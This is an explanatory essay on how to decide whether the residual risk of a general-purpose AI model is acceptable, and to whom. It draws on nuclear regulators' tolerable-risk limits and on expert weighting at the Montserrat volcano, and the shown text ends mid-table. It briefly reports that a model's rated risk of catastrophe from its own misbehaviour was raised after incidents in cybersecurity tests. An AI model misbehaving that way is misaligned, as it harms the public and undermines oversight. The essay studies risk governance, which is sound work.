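# Deciding whether the remaining risk of a general-purpose AI system is acceptable, and to whom

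## What residual risk is and what it means to accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. No dam, drug or aircraft is free of it, so engineers and regulators have long had to decide how much of it to accept, and on whose behalf. Developers of general-purpose AI systems now face that decision each time they release a model, and a single model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a biology protocol.

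Anthropic, an American AI developer, made one such decision on 1 September 2026, when it released a single language model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, open to the general public, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's account of its tests before release, describes the remaining risks. The underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company also rated the risk of the model's own misbehaviour causing a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low", because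 recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less sure. The card's summary does not give a probability for either rating.

The people affected by this release do not benefit from it equally. Anthropic gets the revenue. Subscribers get a stronger model, though its filters will continue to block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it improves the filters. Vetted laboratories get fuller access. People who never use the model get none of this directly, though they may benefit later from a new drug or a better-defended hospital network. They are as exposed to an engineered pathogen as any subscriber, and they had no say in the decision to release the model.

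### The terms, and the order of the decision

In professional risk analysis, "risk" usually means a number, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) keeps the two parts separate and defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The separation matters because very different risks can have the same product. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a thousand deaths both come to a tenth of a death. Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many, so they need to know both the probability and the severity.

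Residual risk depends on whose safeguards one counts. The entry for *residual risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's protective measures from the risk that remains after the user's. A hospital that checks every AI answer by hand faces less risk than the developer's safeguards alone would leave, while someone who gets around the filters creates more.

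A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for judging whether a risk may be taken. It doesn't have to include a number. Koessler and colleagues give several kinds: the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the operator uses the best available technology, or the people affected have consented. A risk threshold is a criterion defined by a probability and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

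AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, as a proxy for risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. An example is Anthropic's line between helping with known weapons and replacing rare experts. The main argument for using these thresholds is that capabilities are easier to test than risk. But risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, which tests of the model don't measure. The risk from the same capability can therefore grow from one year to the next.

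An organisation usually decides whether to accept a risk after comparing it with criteria set in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps drawn from international standards. An organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and repeats the process; otherwise, it may proceed.

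The criteria are set first because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, however large it is. Koessler and colleagues count protection against this as one of the main merits of a threshold. They also note that the pressure then shifts to the estimate, since a company that cannot change the threshold can still understate the risk.

The remaining risk can be unacceptable even when no further safeguards are available. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that designers may bring an autonomous robot's behaviour as close to human values as they can and still leave a risk that is unacceptable to society. Doing everything possible makes the remaining risk acceptable only where a criterion says that effort is enough. Industries that ask for risk to be as low as reasonably practicable commonly also set an upper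 limit that applies however much effort has been made.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The fourth step compares the likelihood and severity of a harm, which are questions of fact even when they are hard to answer, with how much risk is too much, which is a question of value. A virologist's training helps in judging whether a set of instructions would work and how many people the result might kill, but it gives the virologist no special authority on whether faster drug research is worth that risk.

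The limits regulators have set show that facts alone don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the thresholds that different industries and countries apply to accidents killing 1,000 people. The acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, a factor of 100,000. Some of that gap may reflect differences in benefits or in the costs of prevention, but weighing these still requires deciding what a life is worth, what future generations are owed and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

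Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions, did not think experts could answer the value question on the public's behalf by reporting what the public would want. In the article *Acceptable Risk* (1994), he observed that risk professionals disagree about what the public wants, meet its members only occasionally, and lead rather different lives.

The division is less clean in practice, because estimating risk also involves value choices. Somebody has to decide which harms count, over what period, and compared with what. Many AI developers now report marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model, and a competitor's model. If each release is compared only with the one before, every release can be judged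 acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Measurement can't determine which baseline is right, so an expert panel can keep to the facts only if someone else has made these choices and written them down before it starts.

### People accept options

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a critical guide to the problem, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fischhoff and co-authors followed it with the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). Their central claim is that people choose among courses of action, and accept a risk only as part of the option they choose, along with its benefits.

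The 1994 article illustrates this with driving. Someone who decides to drive accepts the danger of the road as part of the trip. The same person may accept more danger to overtake a slow car, or less by delaying the drive home until well after the bars have closed. This behaviour doesn't reflect a fixed level of acceptable risk. It also follows that an option can become unacceptable when a better alternative appears, even if the option's risk hasn't changed. Fischhoff concluded that the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided.

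The US Environmental Protection Agency faced the same difficulty when a court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, pushed it to determine an acceptable risk. The agency surveyed the risks society faces and the standards in use, and found no fixed level that would suit every case. It concluded that acceptability might depend on how certain, severe and reversible the harm is, whether people know about the risk, chose it or are compensated for it, the activity's benefits, and what the alternatives would bring.

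Fischhoff granted that a fixed limit still has uses. It gives designers a clear target and lets a regulator's technical staff check compliance without reopening the political debate each time. A limit can also account for benefits, since whoever sets it can allow more risk for an activity that does more good. The limit then reflects an earlier comparison of options, which holds as long as the benefits and alternatives stay roughly the same. That is a shaky assumption in AI.

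Applied to a release decision, the argument replaces the question of whether a model's risk is acceptable with a choice between releasing it with the present filters, releasing it with stricter ones, restricting it to vetted users, waiting, and not releasing it at all. Anthropic's two configurations combine two of these options. Whoever lists the options has considerable influence over the decision. If the only alternative listed is that a competitor releases something similar next month, almost any release looks harmless by comparison. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

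### Acceptable to whom

Official definitions differ on who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *Acceptable Risk* as residual risk that falls within an organisation's own risk appetite and tolerance. Electropedia (2013) defines *tolerable risk* as risk accepted "based on the current values of society". A release could meet one definition and fail the other. The European Union's AI Act requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems "is judged to be acceptable", but this phrase does not specify who makes the judgement.

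Safety-critical industries name a "risk owner". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety, describes this owner as the one who decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Naming an owner is very useful because it makes someone accountable, but the owner may not be the person the risk falls on. In the paper's own example, the owner accepts that a training method has made a model more sycophantic (more inclined to tell people what they want to hear), but the model will flatter its users.

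The number of people who could be harmed at once matters, as well as who they are. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, while societal risk is the chance that many people die in a single event. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death this year. If the deaths are independent, about one person will die. If they can only all die together, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. A rule based only on individual risk would therefore treat them the same, though a society might reasonably fear the second far more.

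People also differ in whether they chose the risk. A programmer who lets an AI agent act freely on a personal computer has chosen that risk, at least roughly, while someone harmed by a cyberattack has not. Consent cannot be required for every imposed risk, because in a modern society nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, grants that a right not to be exposed to the risk of harm by others seems plausible at first glance, but it would have absurd results if held without qualification. Something besides consent therefore has to justify the risks that people never agreed to.

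Cost-benefit analysis in its rougher forms adds up everyone's gains, subtracts everyone's losses and counts a technology as acceptable if the result is positive. The usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, even if they never do so. Fischhoff objected that losers have little reason to trust that, over many such decisions, later gains will make up for their losses. In the 1994 article, he proposes a much stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He compares a middle-aged worker who lives by the factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. A limit on individual risk treats the two alike, whereas Fischhoff's test distinguishes them because the child gets nothing in return for the risk.

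Taken literally, the test would let one person who stands to lose block almost any technology. Nor could anyone apply it by asking everyone affected, because some technologies expose every person on the planet and getting an informed answer takes a long interview. Fischhoff accepted these limits and settled for general guidance on the trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them. The test then works as a presumption against any technology that fails it, unless its proponents compensate the losers or explain why it deserves an exception.

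*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a more modest tool. It sorts the people concerned into three roles that can overlap: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. The analyst looks for troubling combinations of roles before weighing anything. In the Anthropic release, the company decides and benefits, and its staff share the exposure to a catastrophe. Subscribers benefit and are exposed. Many other people are exposed, benefit slightly if at all, and decide nothing. Because the word "stakeholder" covers anyone in any of these roles, it can make a meeting of developers and customers sound more representative than it is.

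### Why general-purpose systems make this harder

If people accept options in context, it is hard to decide whether to accept a system that has no particular context. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) asks organisations to identify the highest risk they will tolerate "within the contextual or application setting", and to review "off-label" uses. That is sensible advice for a hospital installing a diagnostic tool, but the developer of the underlying model has thousands of settings to consider and could hardly say what the intended use is in many of them. The uses are also hard to separate into good and bad. Finding flaws in source code helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it, so a filter that stops the attackers will also hinder the defenders somewhat.

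Some critics conclude that developers should not answer for downstream uses at all, just as a power company doesn't answer for what people do with electricity. Koessler and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that it calls for a rule about which effects are in scope. They think the case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no intermediate company could be held to account. Those conditions fit an engineered pandemic fairly well but leave out a great deal of slower harm.

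The affected groups are also hard to identify. A landfill's neighbours are easy to find, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, it can be unclear what the downstream effects will be or who will bear them. A developer cannot seek the consent of people it has not identified, or work out whether they benefit overall.

Older industries relied heavily on accident records, but those for general-purpose AI are sparse. Incidents have begun to accumulate, and Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was a response to some of them. But a handful of incidents, mostly caught in testing, is weak evidence of how often a catastrophe would occur, and the systems change faster than a record can build up. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence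 on who might misuse them.

Finally, stolen money, deaths from a weapon, discrimination and a slow loss of public trust are different kinds of harm with no common unit. Some industries accept a worse result on one risk if another improves by at least as much, but someone has to decide what counts as equal. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety policies mostly judge risks one at a time and omit, or leave implicit, how to combine the separate judgements. It is also not settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

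### Two families of methods

Structured expert elicitation addresses the question of fact when there are too few records to answer it. Organisers ask a panel of experts precisely worded questions and follow a fixed procedure for obtaining, combining and recording their quantitative judgements. In the Delphi method, the experts answer in rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Some organisers also ask calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn, to find out how well each expert judges uncertainty. They can then pool the estimates, which means combining them by a stated formula. Outsiders can later see how much the experts disagreed and why, which is hard to learn from a statement agreed by a committee. Ziosi and colleagues think such methods may be necessary for rare and severe AI harms, but say that their limits in this field remain underexplored.

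Multi-attribute decision analysis, also called multi-criteria decision analysis, is a method for dealing with the trade-offs. It starts from a list of options, in line with Fischhoff's argument, and one of its founders, Ralph Keeney, co-authored the 1980 report. Analysts score each option on several attributes, which are measurable aims such as deaths avoided or cost. Each group of stakeholders then supplies swing weights, which reflect how much it values moving an attribute from its worst to its best level among the options. Two groups can agree on every score and still rank the options differently, and comparing their weights shows where they disagree. Because weights alone would let a large enough benefit offset any harm, a group may also set a minimum requirement, a level below which it rejects an option whatever its other merits. Planners have used the approach for decades on problems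 such as where to put nuclear waste. Ziosi and colleagues describe the suitability of this and the other standard techniques for choosing between options as "largely untested" for frontier AI.

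## How nuclear regulators set limits on tolerable risk

Britain published limits on the risk from nuclear power stations in 1988 because a planning inquiry had asked for them. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into a new reactor, Sizewell B, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public, experts and Parliament to debate. Until then, experts had mostly kept the subject to themselves. Some thought the risk estimates were too uncertain for ordinary people to grasp, and others thought discussing them would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

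The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The public response was small. A minister told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments by July of that year (Hansard, 1988). Michael Barnes then examined the document closely at a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to every industry the regulator oversaw, after a draft drew more than 150 responses.

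HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

### The British numbers

The scheme has an upper and a lower boundary. HSE regards a risk above the upper boundary as intolerable, and no ordinary benefit can justify it. A risk below the lower boundary is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator does not ask for further improvements. Between the two, an operator may run the risk only after making it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

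| Annual risk of death | What the figure marks | HSE's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | About the most that such groups already bore in British industry |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that one plant should impose on any member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying on the roads |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations, added in 1992 | Barnes's proposal, which HSE thought new designs could meet |
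| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home |

The workers' figure came from accident statistics, which had gaps. Miners at the coal face, roofers and offshore oil crews ran risks of around 1 in 1,000 a year, and only fishermen and a few small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots ran more. HSE judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, because workers know about the risk and have some choice in taking it, while neighbours have none. It did not explain why it chose a factor of ten. The match with road deaths was a coincidence that HSE pointed out afterwards.

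The benchmark for new stations depended more on what engineering could achieve. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public near a plant. HSE declined to impose that limit on all of British industry, but adopted it for new reactors because they could broadly meet it.

Accidents that kill many people at once needed a separate limit, and HSE had far less to base it on. Its main precedent was Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames. After safety improvements, analysts put the chance of a major accident there at about 1 in 5,000 a year, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable. In 2001 HSE turned this judgment into a general criterion, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. But an official advisory committee had earlier used the same Canvey work to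 set a limit of 500 deaths, ten times as many, at the same frequency.

### What an operator must show

For a risk in the middle band, British courts compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The operator may refuse a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", in the words of a court judgment that HSE quotes in its guidance. A measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is therefore still compulsory. The closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more the operator must spend per unit of safety.

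Suppose 2,000 people live near a nuclear station and each faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death a year from it. Over the station's 40-year working life, the expected toll is 0.8 deaths. A backup pump would halve that, saving 0.4 deaths. In 1992 the Department of Transport valued preventing one road death at £660,000, which HSE thought a reasonable minimum for other accidents, so the pump is worth at least £264,000. If it costs £1 million, that is nearly four times as much. Nobody can say whether this cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE noted that the courts had never fixed a multiplier, and that neither the regulator nor the industry wanted one.

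Nuclear inspectors seldom relied on this calculation. They found it of limited use for assessing reactor designs, because the accident probabilities were too rough and the cost of a safety feature was hard to separate from the cost of the rest of the plant. Operators more often have to show that they follow recognised good practice. In 2001 HSE made this the minimum expectation, whatever the estimated risk.

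### What the comparison with other risks leaves out

Accident statistics show what risks people put up with, but not whether people think those risks are fair or what they would put up with from a reactor. Fischhoff argued that people accept whole options, benefits included, and a roofer's risk comes with a wage. HSE acknowledged that an identical risk from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone, and that many people particularly dread radiation. But it did not derive its limits from any measurement of what the public would tolerate.

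The limits also cover only deaths, and treat all deaths alike. By HSE's figures, a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35. A reactor disaster would also contaminate land and disrupt political life. HSE would have liked to combine all such losses, weighted by their probability, into a single "detriment", but concluded that nobody had agreed on how to value them. It mentioned multi-attribute analysis as one way to include public aversion and political effects, but warned that the weights would be subjective. The limits exclude the benefits of nuclear power, which HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh against the risks.

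By 2001 HSE said that its upper limits "rarely bite". The average worker's risk of death across agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was by then about 1 in 13,000 a year. Public concern often mattered more than the size of the risk. Gas in British homes killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, a rate below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, to bear the risk.

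### The American safety goals

Britain used the comparison with everyday risks to justify a fixed number, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the comparison itself the rule. Its 1986 policy statement aimed for people living near reactors to bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", wording that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Two numerical objectives, given in full in a later NRC policy paper, define "significant". For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

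Under the first objective, a reactor may add a risk of prompt death no greater than a thousandth of the risk of dying in an accident. Around 1980, roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the limit is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million, a year. *Operational Reactor Safety* (Kadak, 2008) explains that the objective covers people living within a mile of the site boundary. If 1,000 people live there, a plant exactly at the limit would kill one of them every 2,000 years on average. If 100,000 people live there, it would kill one every 20 years and still meet the objective, because the rule limits the risk to each person, regardless of how many people are exposed.

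The second objective allows a rough comparison with Britain. HSE put the average person's chance of contracting a fatal cancer at 1 in 300 a year. At that rate, the American rule would allow a plant to add 1 in 300,000, a limit about thirty times stricter than the British one for the public and three times stricter than the benchmark for new stations. This comparison somewhat overstates how strict the American rule is, because the rule averages risk over the people living nearby, whereas HSE protects the person at greatest risk and also requires operators to go below the limit wherever that is reasonably practicable.

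The Commission settled on the figure of 0.1 per cent after workshops and public comment, not by calculation. Many commenters from the industry wanted 1 per cent and thought the stricter figure would be hard to meet, but the Commission did not adopt the looser limit. According to the NRC's history of the policy, the Commission issued the goals in 1983, evaluated them for two years and adopted the final version in 1986. A preliminary NRC statement had also dealt with the trade-off between safety and cost, but neither numerical objective includes a cost test.

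If the limit on reactor risk is set as a percentage of other risks, it tightens when roads and workplaces become safer, even though nothing about reactors has changed. A country with more accidents would also allow more dangerous reactors. Fixed limits avoid this problem but go out of date, as the British limit for workers has.

Neither country gave these numbers the force of law. The American goals were a policy statement that influenced other rules, such as the guidelines for deciding when an existing plant must be improved. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees nuclear sites, has its own numerical targets for accidents. ONR tells its assessors that these targets are not legal limits and that they come from arguments at public inquiries and from policy statements.

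### The British dispute of 2025 and 2026

The 1988 framework is still in use, but the British government now wants the nuclear industry to apply it less cautiously. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister, Fingleton (2025) blamed regulators for costly decisions out of proportion to the risk and argued that the government should define the national standard of tolerable risk itself. The UK government's reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), left the framework and the legal dose limits unchanged. Ministers appointed an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the legal definition could matter well beyond nuclear power, because the same test is used throughout British safety law.

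The government's main example is ONR's target for the radiation that a nuclear site may give a member of the public, 0.02 millisieverts a year. Ministers call this overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. HSE estimated in 1992 that each millisievert carries a 5-in-100,000 risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, 0.02 millisieverts carries a one-in-a-million risk, so the target is the broadly acceptable level expressed as a dose. The average dose of 2.6 millisieverts carries a risk of about 1 in 8,000, which is more than HSE would tolerate from any single plant. Like HSE, ministers are using an everyday risk for comparison, and the one they chose makes the target look absurdly strict. They also say that the target leads to upgrades with "no health benefits". That cannot be strictly true under the model of radiation harm they have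 chosen to keep, in which every dose carries some risk.

Progress has been slow. The panel's report was due in June 2026, and the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September, according to an analysis reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). ONR consulted over the summer on new principles for assessing nuclear safety and expected to publish them in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026). HSE is reviewing its guidance on ALARP but has said that it does not intend to change the framework's principles. The academic critics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the government's programme is based on assumptions and plays down the safety risks.

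### Whether the limits could carry over to AI

The British limit on risk to the public was tolerable partly because few people live close enough to a reactor to face the full risk. An AI system that helps someone start a pandemic could endanger everyone. If all 8 billion people faced a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year from one system, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. At the broadly acceptable level of one in a million, it would still be 8,000. The limits on individual risk therefore can't be applied directly to AI, and an AI limit would have to account for how many people a single event could kill. HSE's criterion for accidents with many deaths does this, but HSE warned that it might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium.

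The total risk also depends on the number of systems. In 1988 HSE proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992 it replaced this with a limit for each plant, because the risks of future designs were unknown and competing companies would make decisions one at a time. AI developers release models under much the same conditions, so a limit on each model would leave the total risk uncontrolled.

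Reactor engineers also had failure records to work from. HSE gives a simplified example in which the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a 1-in-10-million chance a year that both fail. The multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable both systems at once. HSE was much more wary of software, and would not accept that a computer system in a safety role fails less than about once in every 10,000 times it is needed. It also cited experiments in which programmers working independently made similar mistakes, so a backup program could fail alongside the first. Two AI filters trained on similar data could also share weaknesses, and attackers would look for inputs that defeat both.

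A reactor also has one main product, so Parliament could compare nuclear electricity with electricity from coal and decide whether the difference was worth the risk. No single comparison of that kind is possible for a general-purpose AI system.

Defenders of numerical limits for AI can correctly reply that HSE set its own limits while people still disputed the risk estimates. HSE itself warned against taking a calculated chance of one in a million literally. In 1988, after allowing for human error and other things it could not quantify, it put the chance of an uncontrolled release between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year. Its limits for individuals did not depend on those estimates, since HSE based them mostly on the risks in mines, on building sites and on roads. Whoever sets a limit for AI could likewise do so before anyone can estimate the risk well.

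The reply is weaker on whether a system meets the limit. HSE believed that the factors it could not quantify would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten, and it had decades of records from pumps, valves and power supplies to support most of the remaining calculation. Engineers used their own judgement where the data ran out, but for an AI catastrophe nearly every number would have to come from judgement.

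## How experts were weighted at the Montserrat volcano

Volcanologists often have to advise on evacuations with little record of past eruptions. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, evacuated a large population for several months, but no major eruption followed. They had reason to be careful, since an eruption on nearby Martinique had killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902. But the scientists had quarrelled in public during the crisis, and their field lost a lot of credibility.

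In 1994 Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo suggested that volcanologists handle such disagreements with a fixed procedure called the classical model. This method, associated with Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology, weights each expert according to a test. A year later the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting on Montserrat, a British territory of about 12,000 people, after 400 years of quiet. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how scientists on Montserrat became the first to use formal elicitation in a volcanic emergency.

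The volcano takes up a third of the island. The main danger was pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. Over the next decade more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the island's observatory, and nearly all of them took part in the elicitations. They included local technicians, whose views Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored. People answered semi-confidentially, so nobody had to defend an unpopular forecast to politicians or the press.

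Early questions were about an event tree, a branching diagram of what the volcano might do next. The experts estimated the probability that magma would reach the surface, that it would build a lava dome or explode, and that the resulting flows would head towards inhabited areas. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

### How the classical model scores an expert

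Each expert answers calibration questions and target questions from the same field. The target questions are the reason for the exercise, and nobody yet knows their true answers. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The expert judges that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the 5th percentile and a 5 per cent chance of being above the 95th.

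These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers to ten questions should fall in the four intervals about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times. The calibration score measures how far the actual pattern departs from this one. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the standard formulas:

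T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

C = 1 − F(T)

Here N is the number of calibration questions, pₖ is the probability of interval k, and sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in it. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the calibration score C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

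Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, answer ten questions each.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| Term for each outer interval | 2 × ln(2/0.5) = 2.773 | 4 × ln(4/0.5) = 8.318 |
| Term for each inner interval | 3 × ln(3/4.5) = −1.216 | 1 × ln(1/4.5) = −1.504 |
| T, twice the sum of the four terms | 6.22 | 27.25 |
| Calibration score C | 0.10 | 0.000005 |

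With a cut-off of 0.05, Ann keeps some weight and Ben gets none. Four of the ten true answers fell outside Ann's 90 per cent ranges, which would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about one time in 80. She still passes because the score tests for every kind of departure from the expected pattern at once, which makes it less sensitive to this particular fault.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score:

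I = (1/N) × Σ Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The sums run over the questions and the four intervals. For each question, rₖ is the share of the whole plausible range that falls in interval k. The organisers find that range by taking the lowest and highest values any expert gave, extending it if necessary to include the true answer, and adding 10 per cent at each end. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 on that question, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

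The weight is the product of the two scores, unless calibration falls below the cut-off α:

w ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the ranges given by a third expert, Cora. This is the best possible result with ten questions, and it gives her a calibration score of 0.83. Her ranges are wide, so her information score is 0.55, compared with 1.15 for Ann. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.46 for Cora and 0.12 for Ann, so after rescaling Cora gets about 80 per cent of the weight and Ann 20 per cent. If Ann then puts the chance of a large dome collapse at 30 per cent and Cora puts it at 10 per cent, the pooled estimate is 14 per cent, whereas a plain average would be 20 per cent. If a risk limit lies between those two figures, the choice of weights determines whether the risk is judged to be within it.

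In practice, calibration affects an expert's weight far more than information does. Aspinall notes that calibration scores in a panel of ten can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. Experts therefore gain little by pretending to be more certain than they are. In the long run, they get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. The proof of this requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually try different values and keep the one that gives the pooled estimate the best score on the calibration questions.

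### Adjusting the weights

The Montserrat team hurriedly drew up its calibration questions in the first weeks of the crisis. It asked experts, for example, what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and what a well-known evacuation had cost. The team wanted to test judgement about hazards more than scholarship. Aspinall concedes that such a test is harder to justify in volcanology than in a field like weather forecasting.

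The scores gave the best expert 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Analysts can narrow such a gap by multiplying T by a number below one, known as the calibration power. With a power of about a third, the ratio on Montserrat fell to 27 to 1. In the worked example, the same power would raise Ann's calibration score to 0.56 and Ben's to 0.03, cutting the ratio between them from about 19,000 to about 20.

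Aspinall made this adjustment because the people involved often find a narrower spread of weights "more tolerable". In a British study of dam safety, the study's owners wanted at least six of the eleven experts to keep some weight, and the analysts tuned the settings until they did. An outsider who sees only the final weights could easily mistake them for pure measurements of skill. Another drawback is that keeping the weaker experts widens the pooled range. Aspinall considers this a merit in some cases, since the wider range is a more cautious picture of what the group doesn't know.

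Calleo has since found a better reason for reducing the power. The standard score assumes that the calibration questions are independent, but many panels answer several questions about the same thing in different places or years. If that thing behaves unexpectedly, a careful expert can miss on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have failed 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68 per cent of them. In three real studies with 18 to 21 questions each, the answers carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Lowering the calibration power approximately corrects for this, but the analyst should use the questions to estimate how far to lower it, not base it on what the panel will tolerate.

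A panel of AI experts could easily have this problem. Ten calibration questions about next year's test results would mostly measure whether each expert had guessed the overall pace of progress.

### From probabilities to zones

In December 1997 a risk panel appointed by the British government met after a summer and autumn of deaths and explosions. The scientists debated each question before answering it, and could debate it again if their answers were far apart. But the organisers collected individual answers and did not push for a consensus.

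The experts had the most trouble with extreme events. An eruption a hundred times as intense as the largest so far had never occurred on Montserrat. Worldwide, about one eruption of that size occurs every 25 years among some 1,500 volcanoes, a chance of roughly 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year. Many of the scientists thought this volcano too small and its magma too unsuitable for such an eruption, but none would call it impossible. They therefore started with the global average and adjusted it by judgement.

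A computer simulation then combined the probability of each event with estimates of how far it would reach and how many people lived in the area affected. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory published the resulting risk for each of five areas, from the volcano to the north of the island, and labelled the risks using a scale used by Britain's Chief Medical Officer.

| Area | Residents | Annual risk of death from the volcano | Label |
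|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (nearest the volcano) | 0 | 1 in 100 | High |
| 4 | 134 | 1 in 450 | Moderate |
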